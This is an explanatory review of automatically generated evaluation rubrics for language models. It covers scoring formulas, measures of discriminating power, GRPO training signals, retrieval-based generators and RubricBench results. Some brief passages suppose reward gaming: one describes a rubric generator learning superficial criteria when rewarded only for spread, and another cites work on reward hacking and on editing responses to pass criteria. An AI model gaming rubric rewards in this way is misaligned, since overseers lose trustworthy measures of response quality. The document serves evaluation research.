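# Generating evaluation rubrics automatically, and how well the generated criteria tell good responses from bad

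## What a rubric is, and when a criterion discriminates

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for judging a piece of work. The idea comes from education, where rubrics turned unspoken judgments of quality into standards that different graders could apply in the same way (Chen, Han and colleagues, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, 2026). Researchers now use rubrics to grade the answers of large language models, and increasingly have a language model write the rubric too.

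A rubric for a language model usually belongs to a single prompt, the question or instruction that the model receives. It consists of criteria, each of which is one checkable statement about a response, such as "the response names a route without stairs". Each criterion has a weight, a number for its importance. A language model called the judge (or the verifier, or the grader) reads the response and decides whether it meets each criterion. The model that writes the criteria is the rubric generator. Criteria are usually yes-or-no statements, and the arithmetic below assumes that they are, but *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, also allows graded scales and unordered categories.

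Rubrics came into use because many tasks have no answer that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to give answers that earn a higher reward, works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare the answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. No such check exists for a question about a patient's symptoms. One substitute is a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) objects that reward models need large volumes of comparisons and tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. Another substitute is to ask a judge model for a single rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues instead gave the judge a rubric of 7 to 20 items and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the resulting scores. They reported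 a relative gain of up to 31% over the single rating on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, acted as judge in both training and testing, so part of that gain could reflect biases specific to that judge.

### From verdicts to a score

Write w_k for the weight of criterion k, and v_k(y) for the judge's verdict on response y: 1 if the response meets the criterion, 0 if it does not. The score of the response is

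$$s(y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,v_k(y)}{\sum_k \max(w_k,0)}$$

or, in words, the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, use this form, with weights of 5, 3 and 1 for critical, major and minor criteria. The division puts long and short rubrics on one scale.

A negative weight marks a fault. If a rubric has positive weights of 5, 3 and 1 and a penalty of −3, a response that passes the first two criteria and commits the fault scores (8 − 3)/9, or 5/9; without the fault it would score 8/9. Rao and Callison-Burch also clip the result to between 0 and 1. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a variant that gives credit for each fault avoided and divides by the sum of all the weights, ignoring signs, so the same two responses score 8/12 and 11/12. Clipping aside, both formulas rank responses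 in the same order, but the gaps between scores differ, so a score of 0.9 in one study may not be equivalent to 0.9 in another. Some studies instead show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall score.

*RubricBench* (2026), a benchmark of response pairs with human-written rubrics, gives the example of a prompt asking for a walking tour for the elderly. Suppose the rubric has three criteria: the route avoids stairs (weight 5), the plan includes rest breaks (weight 3), and the response mentions public toilets (weight 1). Two answers avoid stairs and include breaks but don't mention toilets, so each scores 8/9. One is still better, because its stops follow a sensible order while the other sends the walkers back and forth across the city.

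Suppose the generator adds a criterion of weight 3 requiring that the stops follow an order that avoids doubling back. Only the better answer passes, so it scores 11/12 and the worse one scores 8/12. If the generator had instead added a criterion of weight 3 requiring at least eight stops, only the worse, overcrowded plan would pass. The gap between the scores would be the same, but the worse answer would have 11/12 and the better one 8/12.

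Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a real example of this in *Chasing the Tail*. The prompt describes a girl with pain near the eye, chills and double vision, and asks for the likely diagnosis. Two answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro named it correctly (an infected clot in a large vein behind the eyes), and each scored 18/20 on the original rubric. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then compared the answers and revised the rubric. Its additions included a criterion of weight 2, that the response call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and one of weight 1, that it note which other nerves the clot may affect. Only one answer met these two criteria, and the scores became 25/27 and 22/27. The revision broke the tie, but the winner depended on which criteria GPT-4.1 added. The losing answer explained more fully how infection could have spread from the tear sac, and a heavy enough criterion on that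 point would have reversed the result.

A large weight does not make a criterion discriminating. Both answers pass the weight-5 criterion in the walking-tour rubric, so it does not separate them. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) explains that points indicate how much a criterion should count, not how strongly its verdict distinguishes the responses at hand. It adds that quite different patterns of verdicts can produce the same total. With weights of 5, 3, 1 and 3, an answer that meets only the criteria of weight 5 and 1 scores 6/12. An answer that meets only the two criteria of weight 3 gets the same score, even though the two answers differ on every criterion.

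Their own remedy borrows from the theory of examinations, which gives each question two numbers. If z is the quality of a response, the probability that it passes a criterion is

$$P = \Phi\big(a\,(z-b)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, rising from 0 to 1. The difficulty b is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing. The discrimination a sets how steeply that chance rises around b. Take two responses of quality 0 and 1, and a criterion with a = 1. If its difficulty is 0.5, they pass with probability 0.31 and 0.69, a gap of 0.38. If its difficulty is −2, the probabilities are 0.977 and 0.999, and the gap shrinks to 0.02. The steepness is the same in both cases; the second criterion is merely too easy for these responses. So whether a criterion discriminates depends on the responses as well as on its wording, and one that separated a model's answers last month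 may be useless once the model has improved. A criterion that all the responses under comparison now pass is saturated. (The model assumes that all the criteria in a rubric track one underlying quality, which is a strong assumption for a rubric that mixes, say, factual accuracy with tone.)

### Four measures of discriminating power

Discriminating power is the extent to which a criterion or rubric gives better responses higher scores than worse ones. Researchers measure it in several ways, depending partly on which responses they have. The policy is the model being trained. An on-policy response is sampled from the current policy, while an off-policy response comes from anywhere else, such as a stronger model or a rewrite. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label from a person or a model marking the better one.

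Pair accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the rubric picks the preferred response. Rubrics produce many ties, and the definition doesn't specify how to count them. If a rubric gets 50 of 100 pairs right, gets 20 wrong and ties on 30, its accuracy is 50% if ties count as errors, 65% if they earn half credit, and 71% if the analyst drops them. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, count ties as errors, as do Zhang and colleagues. Tkachenko and colleagues discard every pair whose scores lie within 0.10 of each other. These differences make results hard to compare across studies. When ties count as errors, a rubric can also score below 50% without doing worse than random guessing.

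A criterion's strong–weak edge is its pass rate on a stronger model's responses minus its pass rate on a weaker model's, so computing it needs no preference labels. If 4 of 5 strong responses and 1 of 3 weak responses pass, the edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. Of the 15 possible pairs of a strong and a weak response, only the strong one passes in 8, only the weak one passes in 1, and the other 6 are ties, so the edge is also (8 − 1)/15. Tkachenko and colleagues use the edge to choose and discard criteria. They adapted it from a filter in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's theory, a criterion has a positive edge when its verdicts lean toward the truly preferred response. The strong–weak version substitutes the stronger model's response for the truly preferred one, on the assumption that the stronger model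 usually answers better. The estimate is also coarse with as few samples as in this example, where one more weak response passing would lower the edge by 0.33.

Spread is the standard deviation of the scores within a group of responses to the same prompt, or its square, the variance. Computing it requires no labels or second model. A related measure is the tie rate, the share of pairs of responses in the group whose scores are practically equal.

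The last measure is pair accuracy among only the best responses. It matters for training because an improving policy produces more and more of its answers in that range. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from 1,000 prompts alone and compared the resulting scores with GPT-4.1's own preferences. The preferred response scored higher in 66.2% of pairs sampled from a weak base model, but in only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger model of the same family. Ties count as errors, so some of the drop may come from tied scores rather than from higher scores for the wrong response.

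These measures can give very different results. In the table below, four rubrics score the same five answers. A is truly the best answer and E is the worst.

| Rubric | A | B | C | D | E | Pair accuracy | Standard deviation | A above B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 10 of 10 | 0.014 | yes |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 9 of 10 | 0.30 | no |
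| R | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 7 of 10 | 0.30 | yes |
| S | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 of 10 | 0.30 | no |

Rubric P ranks every pair of answers correctly but barely separates them. Rubric S separates them about twenty times as widely but ranks every pair in the wrong order. Q has higher pair accuracy than R, but R is better for picking the single best answer. S illustrates a general problem. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) points out that reversing every yes and no leaves the spread of the verdicts unchanged but reverses the ranking, so a generator rewarded only for spread could learn to write criteria that split responses on superficial grounds.

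The strong–weak edge can also give a different result from the other measures. Suppose all five strong responses use headings and none of the three weak ones do. A criterion that asks for headings then has the highest possible edge, 1.00, but zero spread among the strong responses. A criterion can also have a negative edge and still help rank the strong responses. Suppose three of the five strong responses and two of the three weak ones pass, so the edge is 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07. If the three strong responses that pass are the best three, the criterion orders 6 of the 10 pairs of strong responses correctly and ties on the other 4.

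Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) formalized the conflict between accuracy and spread in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, which covers reward models in general rather than rubrics. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on the distances between them and limits how fast training can go. They proved a lower bound on the time a policy needs to gain a fixed amount of reward. The bound scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. A perfectly accurate reward can therefore produce slower progress than a much less accurate one. They also warn that accuracy on a benchmark's off-policy pairs may mislead, since the reward is applied only to on-policy responses during training.

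### Equal scores give no training signal

Any reinforcement learning method of the usual kind can take a rubric score as its reward, but most studies of generated rubrics use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the policy produces a group of responses, 16 of them in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues. The judge scores each one. The algorithm then compares every score r_i with the rest of its group:

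$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

where μ is the group's mean score, σ its standard deviation, and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result, A_i, is the advantage of response i. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.

If four responses to the walking-tour prompt all score 8/9, each score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Some versions of the formula leave out ε, which makes the result undefined, and the usual implementations then set it to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains.) The policy learns nothing from the prompt, even if one of the four answers is much better than the others. The same is true if all four get the same low score.

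If we add the criterion about doubling back and one response passes it, that response scores 11/12 and the other three score 8/12, giving advantages of about +1.73 and −0.58. A weight of 1 or 5 would give the same advantages, because dividing by σ cancels the scale. When a single criterion splits a group, the advantages depend only on which responses it favors. If we used the criterion about eight stops instead, the overcrowded plan would get the +1.73.

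The same cancellation reduces the penalty for a narrow spread, since GRPO rescales the scores of rubric P to match the spread of any other evenly spaced set. Even so, Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory held in experiments with this family of methods. Exact ties are a more common problem for rubrics. Yes-or-no verdicts allow few possible totals (with weights of 5, 3 and 1, unequal scores differ by at least 1/9), so the responses in a group often all get the same score.

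Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model that alternated between answering prompts and writing rubrics, and inspected it on 100 fixed prompts at five points in training. Through step 800, between 27% and 32% of the groups of answers had no spread in their scores, and at step 1,000 the share was 44%. The spread alone does not show whether the rubric failed to separate answers that really differ or the model produced much the same answer every time, in which case no rubric could help.

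Rubrics can also break ties left by a cruder reward. In *ARBOR* (2026), agents search for answers to questions and receive a basic reward that depends on the final answer. Among groups where every attempt earned the same basic reward, adding rubric scores made the rewards differ in 32–42% of groups, and the effect was largest where every attempt had failed. These figures measure how often the rubric scores broke a tie, not whether the better search got the higher score.

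### Describing a good answer and telling two answers apart

A rubric can describe what a good answer to the prompt contains or what makes one answer better than another, and a criterion may do one without the other. Avoiding stairs is the most important requirement of a tour for elderly walkers, but it did not separate the two plans. The demand for eight stops did separate them, although it had no basis in the request. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a valid criterion may become uninformative once every response satisfies it, while a discriminative one may encode an unsupported requirement.

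Whether a rubric puts the task's requirements or the differences between responses first depends on what its writer sees. RubricBench's annotators see only the instruction. The protocol hides the candidate responses so that annotators can't fit the criteria to an answer they already like, and it excludes any criterion that depends on features of a particular response. The annotators write down what the task requires, including what it only implies. For example, a tour for the elderly needs rest breaks even if the prompt doesn't mention them. A generator that reads two answers and lists their differences is better at finding criteria that separate them, but it can miss requirements that both answers meet. If only one tour doubles back and both avoid stairs, the generator will find the doubling back but may never write a criterion about stairs.

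Researchers disagree about whether criteria of that last sort belong in a rubric. Tkachenko and colleagues would leave out basic criteria that any existing model passes, since each criterion takes a judge time and adds a chance of error. Liu and Wang deliberately keep requirements that every acceptable response meets, even when no pair of responses differs on them. Tkachenko and colleagues have the stronger case when the task is to rank two finished answers, because a criterion that both pass adds the same amount to both totals and cannot change their order. The criterion can still matter in training, because the policy changes. If the policy starts to propose routes with stairs, only a rubric that kept the criterion deducts 5/12 from the score.

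Liu and Wang also tested the effect of training a generator to discriminate. Their generator writes criteria from the instruction alone. In a further round of training, they rewarded it only when its rubric led the judge to score the preferred response in a pair above the rejected one. Pair accuracy rose, but the generator's rubrics agreed less with those written by experts. Although the test covers one small generator that they built themselves, it suggests that higher pair accuracy alone is not evidence that a rubric describes the task more faithfully.

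## Writing criteria from the prompt alone

The simplest way to generate a rubric is to show a language model the prompt, before any response exists, and ask for criteria in a single call. A baseline in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses a typical instruction with three steps. The model first identifies the type of task, the form the answer should take and the constraints stated in the prompt. It then sketches what a strong answer would cover and lists the most likely ways to fail. Finally, it writes 4 to 7 questions that a judge can check one at a time, and outputs only those questions.

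Tkachenko and colleagues tell the generator to put one requirement in each criterion, since a yes or no on "names the drug and the dose" doesn't show which one is missing. Each criterion must also be self-contained, because their judge sees the response and one criterion but not the prompt. The judge couldn't use "gives the correct dose", so the criterion has to state the dose. Criteria shouldn't overlap, because two criteria on the same point double its weight. The instruction in *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) also bans generic, vague and trivially true criteria, which are the faults critics most often find in this method.

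### The checklists of 2024

Early versions left less to the model. For *CheckEval* (2024), Lee, Kim and colleagues chose the qualities to judge, such as fluency, divided each into parts, such as grammar and readability, and wrote a starting question for each part. GPT-4o then added variants and more detailed questions, and a filtering step removed duplicates and any question where "yes" didn't indicate better writing. The same checklist was used for every text of a given kind, and a text's score was the share of questions answered "yes". Lee and colleagues found that when a model also chose the parts, it often strayed from the benchmark's definitions, for example by confusing coherence with fluency.

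TICK, which Cook and colleagues published the same year, replaced the human-chosen qualities with two to eight yes-or-no questions that a model wrote for each prompt. It used no weights or reference answer. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) rebuilt TICK with GPT-5 mini as generator and GPT-5 as judge and tested it on 100 preference pairs. The preferred response scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 15. For a method that first compares sample responses, the corresponding counts were 70, 16 and 14. The difference is too small to rank the two methods. The pairs may also have been easy, since Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's prompt-only rubrics did far worse on responses from a stronger model.

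Changing the instruction seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write checklists under six different instructions, including TICK's, and gave them to eight judge models. No instruction was consistently best. When the judges compared pairs of responses, six of the eight did worst with no checklist, so even a mediocre list helped somewhat. But in the checklists that made one small judge model agree less with people, about 40% of the items were harmful, meaning that deleting them improved agreement, usually slightly. Many of these items matched ones that people had written for the same prompts, so the human ratings may be partly at fault.

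### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues added graded importance and wrote rubrics on a much larger scale. They wanted criteria that reflect expert knowledge, cover several aspects of quality, differ in importance and make sense on their own. GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts, and OpenAI's o3-mini did the same for about 20,000 science prompts. Each criterion has a short title, a one-sentence description and a weight, and belongs to one of four categories:

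| Category | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | a critical fact or safety check | 5 |
| Important | key reasoning or completeness | 3 to 4 |
| Optional | useful extra depth or style | 1 to 2 |
| Pitfall | a common mistake or omission | −1 or −2 |

The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, close to the permitted minimum. In training, Gunjal and colleagues either replaced the generator's weights with a fixed weight for each category (1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and, for avoiding a pitfall, 0.9) or had the judge weigh the criteria itself and return a single rating. The single rating worked better overall.

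One medical prompt gives the weight and blood chemistry of a man with severe acidosis and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the safe course is to start with about 150. The rubric has two Essential criteria, one for applying the formula and one for recommending about 150 mEq. Other criteria cover the reason for a partial dose, the steps of the calculation and the use of the patient's figures. An answer that applies the formula correctly but recommends all 780 mEq without a warning fails the dosing criterion, which makes it invalid by the instruction's definition. But a weighted sum can't make one failed criterion invalidate the whole answer, so with the generator's weights this answer can still score 7/22, getting 5 points for the formula and 3 for the patient's figures and losing 1 for the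 pitfall.

### What a reference answer changes

The figure of 150 mEq came from a reference answer. In the main version of Rubrics as Rewards, the generator receives an ideal answer along with each question, so it does not strictly work from the prompt alone. The ideal answer stands in for an expert and comes with a warning that it may not be exhaustive. How much it contributes to the criteria depends on the answer. For a question about the solubility of boric acid, the reference answer says only that the acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, and one of the seven criteria restates this. The generator based the other six on the question and its training. One of them, with a weight of 4, covers the effect of "immulcifiers", a word copied from the question and presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers".

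Gunjal and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts with different rubrics and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 35.9% with rubrics written with a reference, 34.8% with the physicians' own rubrics, and 32.0% with rubrics written without a reference. The last score was about the same as the 31.7% it reached when the judge had no rubric and rated each response by comparing it with the reference.

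Using a better model to generate the rubrics did not make up for the lack of references. In a second comparison, without references, scores ranged from 31.1% with rubrics from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 34.2% with rubrics from GPT-4o. Rubrics from the smallest generator, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, gave a score of 31.9%, close to the 32.4% with o3-mini's. These models are now old, and stronger ones may already contain more of the information that the references supplied.

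Gunjal and colleagues also tested rubrics on pairs made of a physician-approved answer and a copy that OpenAI's o3 had deliberately made worse. Judges picked the better answer most often with reference-based rubrics, less often with prompt-only rubrics, and least often with no rubric. This test probably favors reference-based rubrics, because the approved answer was likely also the reference from which the generator wrote its criteria.

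### A generic criterion and a specific one

In one HealthBench prompt, a woman in labor at a small rural health post, with no advanced equipment or surgery unit, asks what to do if there are complications. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, compare the physicians' rubric with one that Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, wrote from the prompt alone. Here are two criteria from each, slightly reworded:

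| Generic (Qwen3-14B) | Specific (physicians) |
|---|---|
| Gives clear steps for contacting emergency services or arranging transport | If the umbilical cord comes out first, says to raise the hips and not push the cord back |
| Lists warning signs that call for emergency transfer, such as heavy bleeding | For heavy bleeding after the birth, advises massaging the uterus, cold packs and salty water |

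Almost any sensible answer meets the criteria on the left. The criteria on the right distinguish an answer that would help in the emergency from one that only urges the woman to get help, but writing them takes medical knowledge that the prompt doesn't contain. Specific criteria can still be wrong. The same physicians' rubric gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labor and deducts 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

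Five of the ten criteria in Qwen3-14B's rubric also carry negative points but describe good behavior, such as not playing down the urgency (−4). A judge that takes them literally will mark them as met and deduct the points. The positive points add up to 17 and the negative ones to −17, so a response that does everything right scores 0. The boric acid rubric also has a criterion with this fault. Across 300 prompts, physician-written responses averaged −0.035 on rubrics of this kind and 0.366 on the physicians' rubrics. Reversed signs may partly explain the gap.

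### Showing the generator rubrics for similar prompts

Dhole and Agichtein's remedy, RubricRAG, gives the generator examples. It converts each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning, finds the 20 most similar prompts in a collection with human-written rubrics, and places those prompts and rubrics before the new one. The generator needs no training. Dhole and Agichtein compared RubricRAG with using the prompt alone, with adding 20 random examples, and with two ways of training the generator on physicians' rubrics. The first, fine-tuning, teaches the generator to reproduce those rubrics word for word. The second, reinforcement learning, rewards it mainly for similarity to those rubrics and less for format, variety and length.

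Their similarity measure pairs each criterion with its closest counterpart. For n generated criteria ĉ_j, m physician-written criteria c_i and a similarity s between 0 and 1,

$$P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \max_i s(\hat c_j,c_i),\qquad R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \max_j s(c_i,\hat c_j),\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

P is low when the generator adds criteria that the physicians didn't have, and R is low when it misses some of theirs. The table gives F₁ twice, once with s based on shared wording (measured by ROUGE-L) and once with s based on a small model's rating of similarity in meaning. To test usefulness, a judge scored one physician-written response per prompt with the generated rubric and with the physicians' rubric. The last column gives the rank correlation between the two sets of scores over 300 prompts.

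| Generator | Wording | Meaning | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 0.192 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Random examples | 0.237 | 0.548 | 0.466 |
| Similar examples (RubricRAG) | 0.269 | 0.567 | 0.545 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.253 | 0.481 | 0.457 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.248 | 0.551 | 0.331 |

RubricRAG did best on all three measures. The fine-tuned generator came second in wording but last in meaning, below even the untrained model, and its scores tracked the physicians' slightly less well than those from random examples did. It had apparently learned more about how physicians phrase criteria than about what they look for. The reinforcement-learning generator is a starker case, although Dhole and Agichtein emphasize it less. Its rubrics were closer to the physicians' in both wording and meaning than the untrained model's were, but its scores agreed with the physicians' the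 least of any method.

The correlation is seriously limited as a measure of how well rubrics tell good responses from bad. With only one response per prompt, it shows whether two rubrics agree on which prompts received good answers, but not whether they would rank two answers to the same prompt alike. Dhole and Agichtein also ran a test with pairs, in which RubricRAG also beat the prompt alone and random examples. But they produced the bad responses by having a model follow rubrics for unrelated prompts, and such responses should be easy to spot.

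Retrieval reduced the share of physicians' criteria with no close counterpart from 56% to 41%, but it also made the rubrics more repetitive. For the woman in labor, four of RubricRAG's twelve criteria, each adding or subtracting 10 points, concern prompt transfer to a better-equipped hospital. None mentions the umbilical cord. The method also needs rubrics that experts have already written for similar prompts, which limits its use in a new field. However, about 100 prompts were enough to improve similarity on a second benchmark of research questions.

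### Cheap and fixed in advance, but easy to pass

One advantage of writing criteria from the prompt alone is low cost. GPT-4o wrote about 155,000 criteria for the medical prompts in Rubrics as Rewards, more than three times as many as HealthBench's physicians wrote, and each rubric can grade any number of responses. Writing the criteria before the responses exist also prevents favoritism, as with RubricBench's annotators, and gives every judge the same criteria. When *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, replaced free-form ratings with a fixed checklist generated once per question, the correlation between different judges' scores rose from 0.35 to 0.82. However, judges' scores can agree even when the checklist is poor, and the comparison did not include human experts.

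The main objection to criteria written from the prompt alone, as Tkachenko and colleagues put it, is that they are too shallow to separate strong responses from weak ones. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), a wrong answer can pass either because the rubric omits an essential criterion or because it words one too loosely. Dhole and Agichtein found that even human-written criteria can be too broad. When judges used criteria that apply to many prompts, they often passed both the good and the bad response, which produced many ties.

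Newer generators still have this problem. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had three recent models (Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5) write rubrics for 105 HealthBench prompts from the prompt alone. All three were middling by the usual measures, including Dhole and Agichtein's. The similarity figure also depended heavily on the instruction for rating similarity, falling from about 0.5 with the original to as low as 0.1 with a stricter one.

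They then had GPT-5.6 Terra, which had written the responses, edit each one as little as possible so that it passed every generated criterion, and counted how many of the physicians' criteria it newly passed. Qwen's rubrics led to no net gain, and Opus 5's led to a small but statistically significant one. Editing responses to fail every generated criterion substantially lowered their scores on the physicians' rubrics. One would expect this of generic criteria, because an answer that breaks them is bad, but one that meets them all may still lack the details that physicians look for. Scores on the generated rubrics also did not reliably rise when Terra revised its responses to satisfy all the physicians' criteria.

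## How far generated rubrics fall short of human-written ones

Comparing generated criteria with physicians' lists shows how the two differ, but not how often the difference changes which of two responses is judged better. *RubricBench*, which Junyi Zhou, Qiyuan Zhang and colleagues released in March 2026, measures this directly. It contains 1,147 pairs of responses to prompts in chat, instruction following, science, code and safety. Each pair has a label showing which response people preferred and a rubric from human annotators.

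Zhou and colleagues took the pairs from public preference benchmarks and kept hard ones, looking for demanding instructions and for pairs whose surface features point to the wrong answer. One filter picks out pairs in which the rejected response is at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, because judges tend to favor longer responses. Nine annotators wrote the rubrics from the instructions alone. Some were practitioners in the relevant subjects, and others were doctoral candidates in computer science or related fields.

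For every pair of responses, each judge model picks the one it considers better with no rubric, with a self-generated rubric, and with the human rubric. The judge writes the self-generated rubric from the instruction before it grades. With either rubric, it checks both responses against the criteria before naming a winner. It can't declare a tie, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Human-written | Self-generated | No rubric | Human minus self-generated |
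|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 85.3 | 58.0 | 56.4 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 84.9 | 57.8 | 38.8 | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7 | 56.4 | 52.0 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2 | 59.3 | 56.9 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9 | 54.6 | 51.5 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5 | 60.4 | 57.3 | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4 | 46.7 | 40.2 | 26.7 |

Judges score 22 to 28 points higher with human-written rubrics than with self-generated ones, and the gap is nearly as large for strong judges as for weak ones. Using a self-generated rubric instead of none helps far less, adding between 1.6 and 6.5 points for six of the seven judges. The seventh, DeepSeek-v3.2, gained 19 points, but the first 11 only brought it up to chance.

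The gap also varies greatly by subject. These are Gemini-3-Flash's results with the same instruction for writing rubrics:

| Area | Self-generated | Human-written | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 74.2 | 85.5 | 11.3 |
| Science | 65.2 | 84.4 | 19.2 |
| Chat | 54.4 | 82.1 | 27.7 |
| Code | 59.0 | 88.2 | 29.2 |
| Safety | 25.3 | 91.3 | 66.0 |

The gap is smallest for instruction following, probably because those prompts state most of their requirements outright. On safety pairs, the self-generated rubrics led the judge to prefer the wrong response three times out of four. In one prompt, the user asks for a lingering description of a real singer's headless body. The human-written rubric requires a brief, respectful refusal, while the generated one checks whether the response supplies the sensory details.

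### More sampling and refinement did not help

Zhou and colleagues tried to close the gap with more computation. Raising the number of generated samples from 4 to 32 lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8% and left Gemini-3-Flash's at about 57%. Two rounds of refinement lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 46.7% to 45.7% and raised Gemini-3-Flash's from 58.0% to 58.2%.

Adding two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric helped Gemini-3-Flash much more than adding a full generated list. The model reached 75.4% with two human criteria and 85.3% with eight.

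These tests show that asking the same model again doesn't supply what is missing. Other automatic methods may still work, since *Support Vector Rubrics*, which learns its criteria from preference pairs, reports 82.8% on the same benchmark.

### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of the requirements that matter which a rubric contains. RubricBench estimates it by treating the human rubric as the full list of requirements. Suppose the human rubric has M criteria and the generated one has K. Let H be the number of human criteria that at least one generated criterion matches, and U the number of generated criteria that match no human criterion. Then

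$$\text{recall}=\frac{H}{M},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{U}{K},\qquad \text{precision}=1-\frac{U}{K}$$

Structural F₁ is 2PR/(P + R), as in Dhole and Agichtein's measure, with P for precision and R for recall.

Say the human rubric has five criteria and the generated rubric has ten. If three of the ten match, and between them they cover two of the human criteria, recall is 2/5, the hallucination rate is 7/10 and structural F₁ is 0.34. The five generators that Zhou and colleagues measured did about this well or worse:

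| Generator | Criteria per rubric | Recall (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Structural F₁ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3 | 74.1 | 24.8 |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4 | 54.1 | 38.3 |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4 | 76.2 | 28.3 |
| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5 | 72.6 | 31.5 |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8 | 68.7 | 38.2 |

(The F₁ values are slightly lower than the formula gives for the average recall and precision, presumably because Zhou and colleagues computed F₁ for each prompt and then averaged.)

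CheckEval recovered the most human criteria but still missed nearly half of them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that its lead may come from the qualities people choose for it at the start. List length alone doesn't explain the lead, since OpenRubrics writes slightly longer lists and recovers fewer of the human criteria. RocketEval has the lowest hallucination rate, but it writes only four or five criteria and misses about two thirds of the human ones.

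Structural F₁ is a poor guide to how well a judge can pick the better response using a generated rubric. With Gemini-3-Flash as judge, accuracy was 56.6% with RocketEval's rubrics and 56.8% with Auto-Rubric's, although RocketEval's F₁ is ten points higher. CheckEval's recall is twice TICK's, but with DeepSeek-v3.2 as judge its accuracy was only 3.4 points higher. The structural figures may not come from the same underlying models as the accuracies. Perhaps generators mostly recover criteria that both responses in a hard pair satisfy, so recovering more of them changes few verdicts.

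### Wrong, or merely different?

The hallucination rate counts generated criteria that match no human-written one, whether or not the generator made something up. To match, a generated criterion must accept and reject essentially the same responses as a human one, so a broader or vaguer version of a human criterion counts as a hallucination.

In the example of the walking tour for the elderly, suppose the human rubric has a criterion that the route avoids stairs. A generator might write that the route suits people with limited mobility, avoids steep hills, or has at least eight stops. None of these matches the human criterion, so all three raise the hallucination rate equally. But the mobility criterion is a looser version of the human one, the hill criterion is a sensible requirement that the annotators left out, and only the eight-stop minimum has no basis in the request.

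The matching is also imperfect. A small Qwen model labeled the matches, and its labels agreed with those of human experts on 79% of 200 sampled criteria. That agreement is modest, because when about 70% of criteria have no match, a program that always answered "no match" would be right about 70% of the time on a representative sample. Skalnes and colleagues' results on HealthBench also depended on how a match was defined. Their lowest similarity figures came from counting a match only if one criterion logically implied the other.

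Another test in RubricBench suggests that most unmatched criteria have some basis. Claude Haiku 4.5 read each criterion with its instruction and rated how necessary it was from 1 to 5, where 1 means irrelevant or invented. It gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of 732 generated criteria and 10.1% of 574 human ones. If the generated criteria in this sample are typical, at least two thirds of the unmatched criteria had some connection to the request. Generated criteria were also more often both rigid and unnecessary (13.7%, against 8.4% for human criteria), for example by insisting on a format that nobody requested. Such criteria can fail a good answer for a reason the user doesn't care about.

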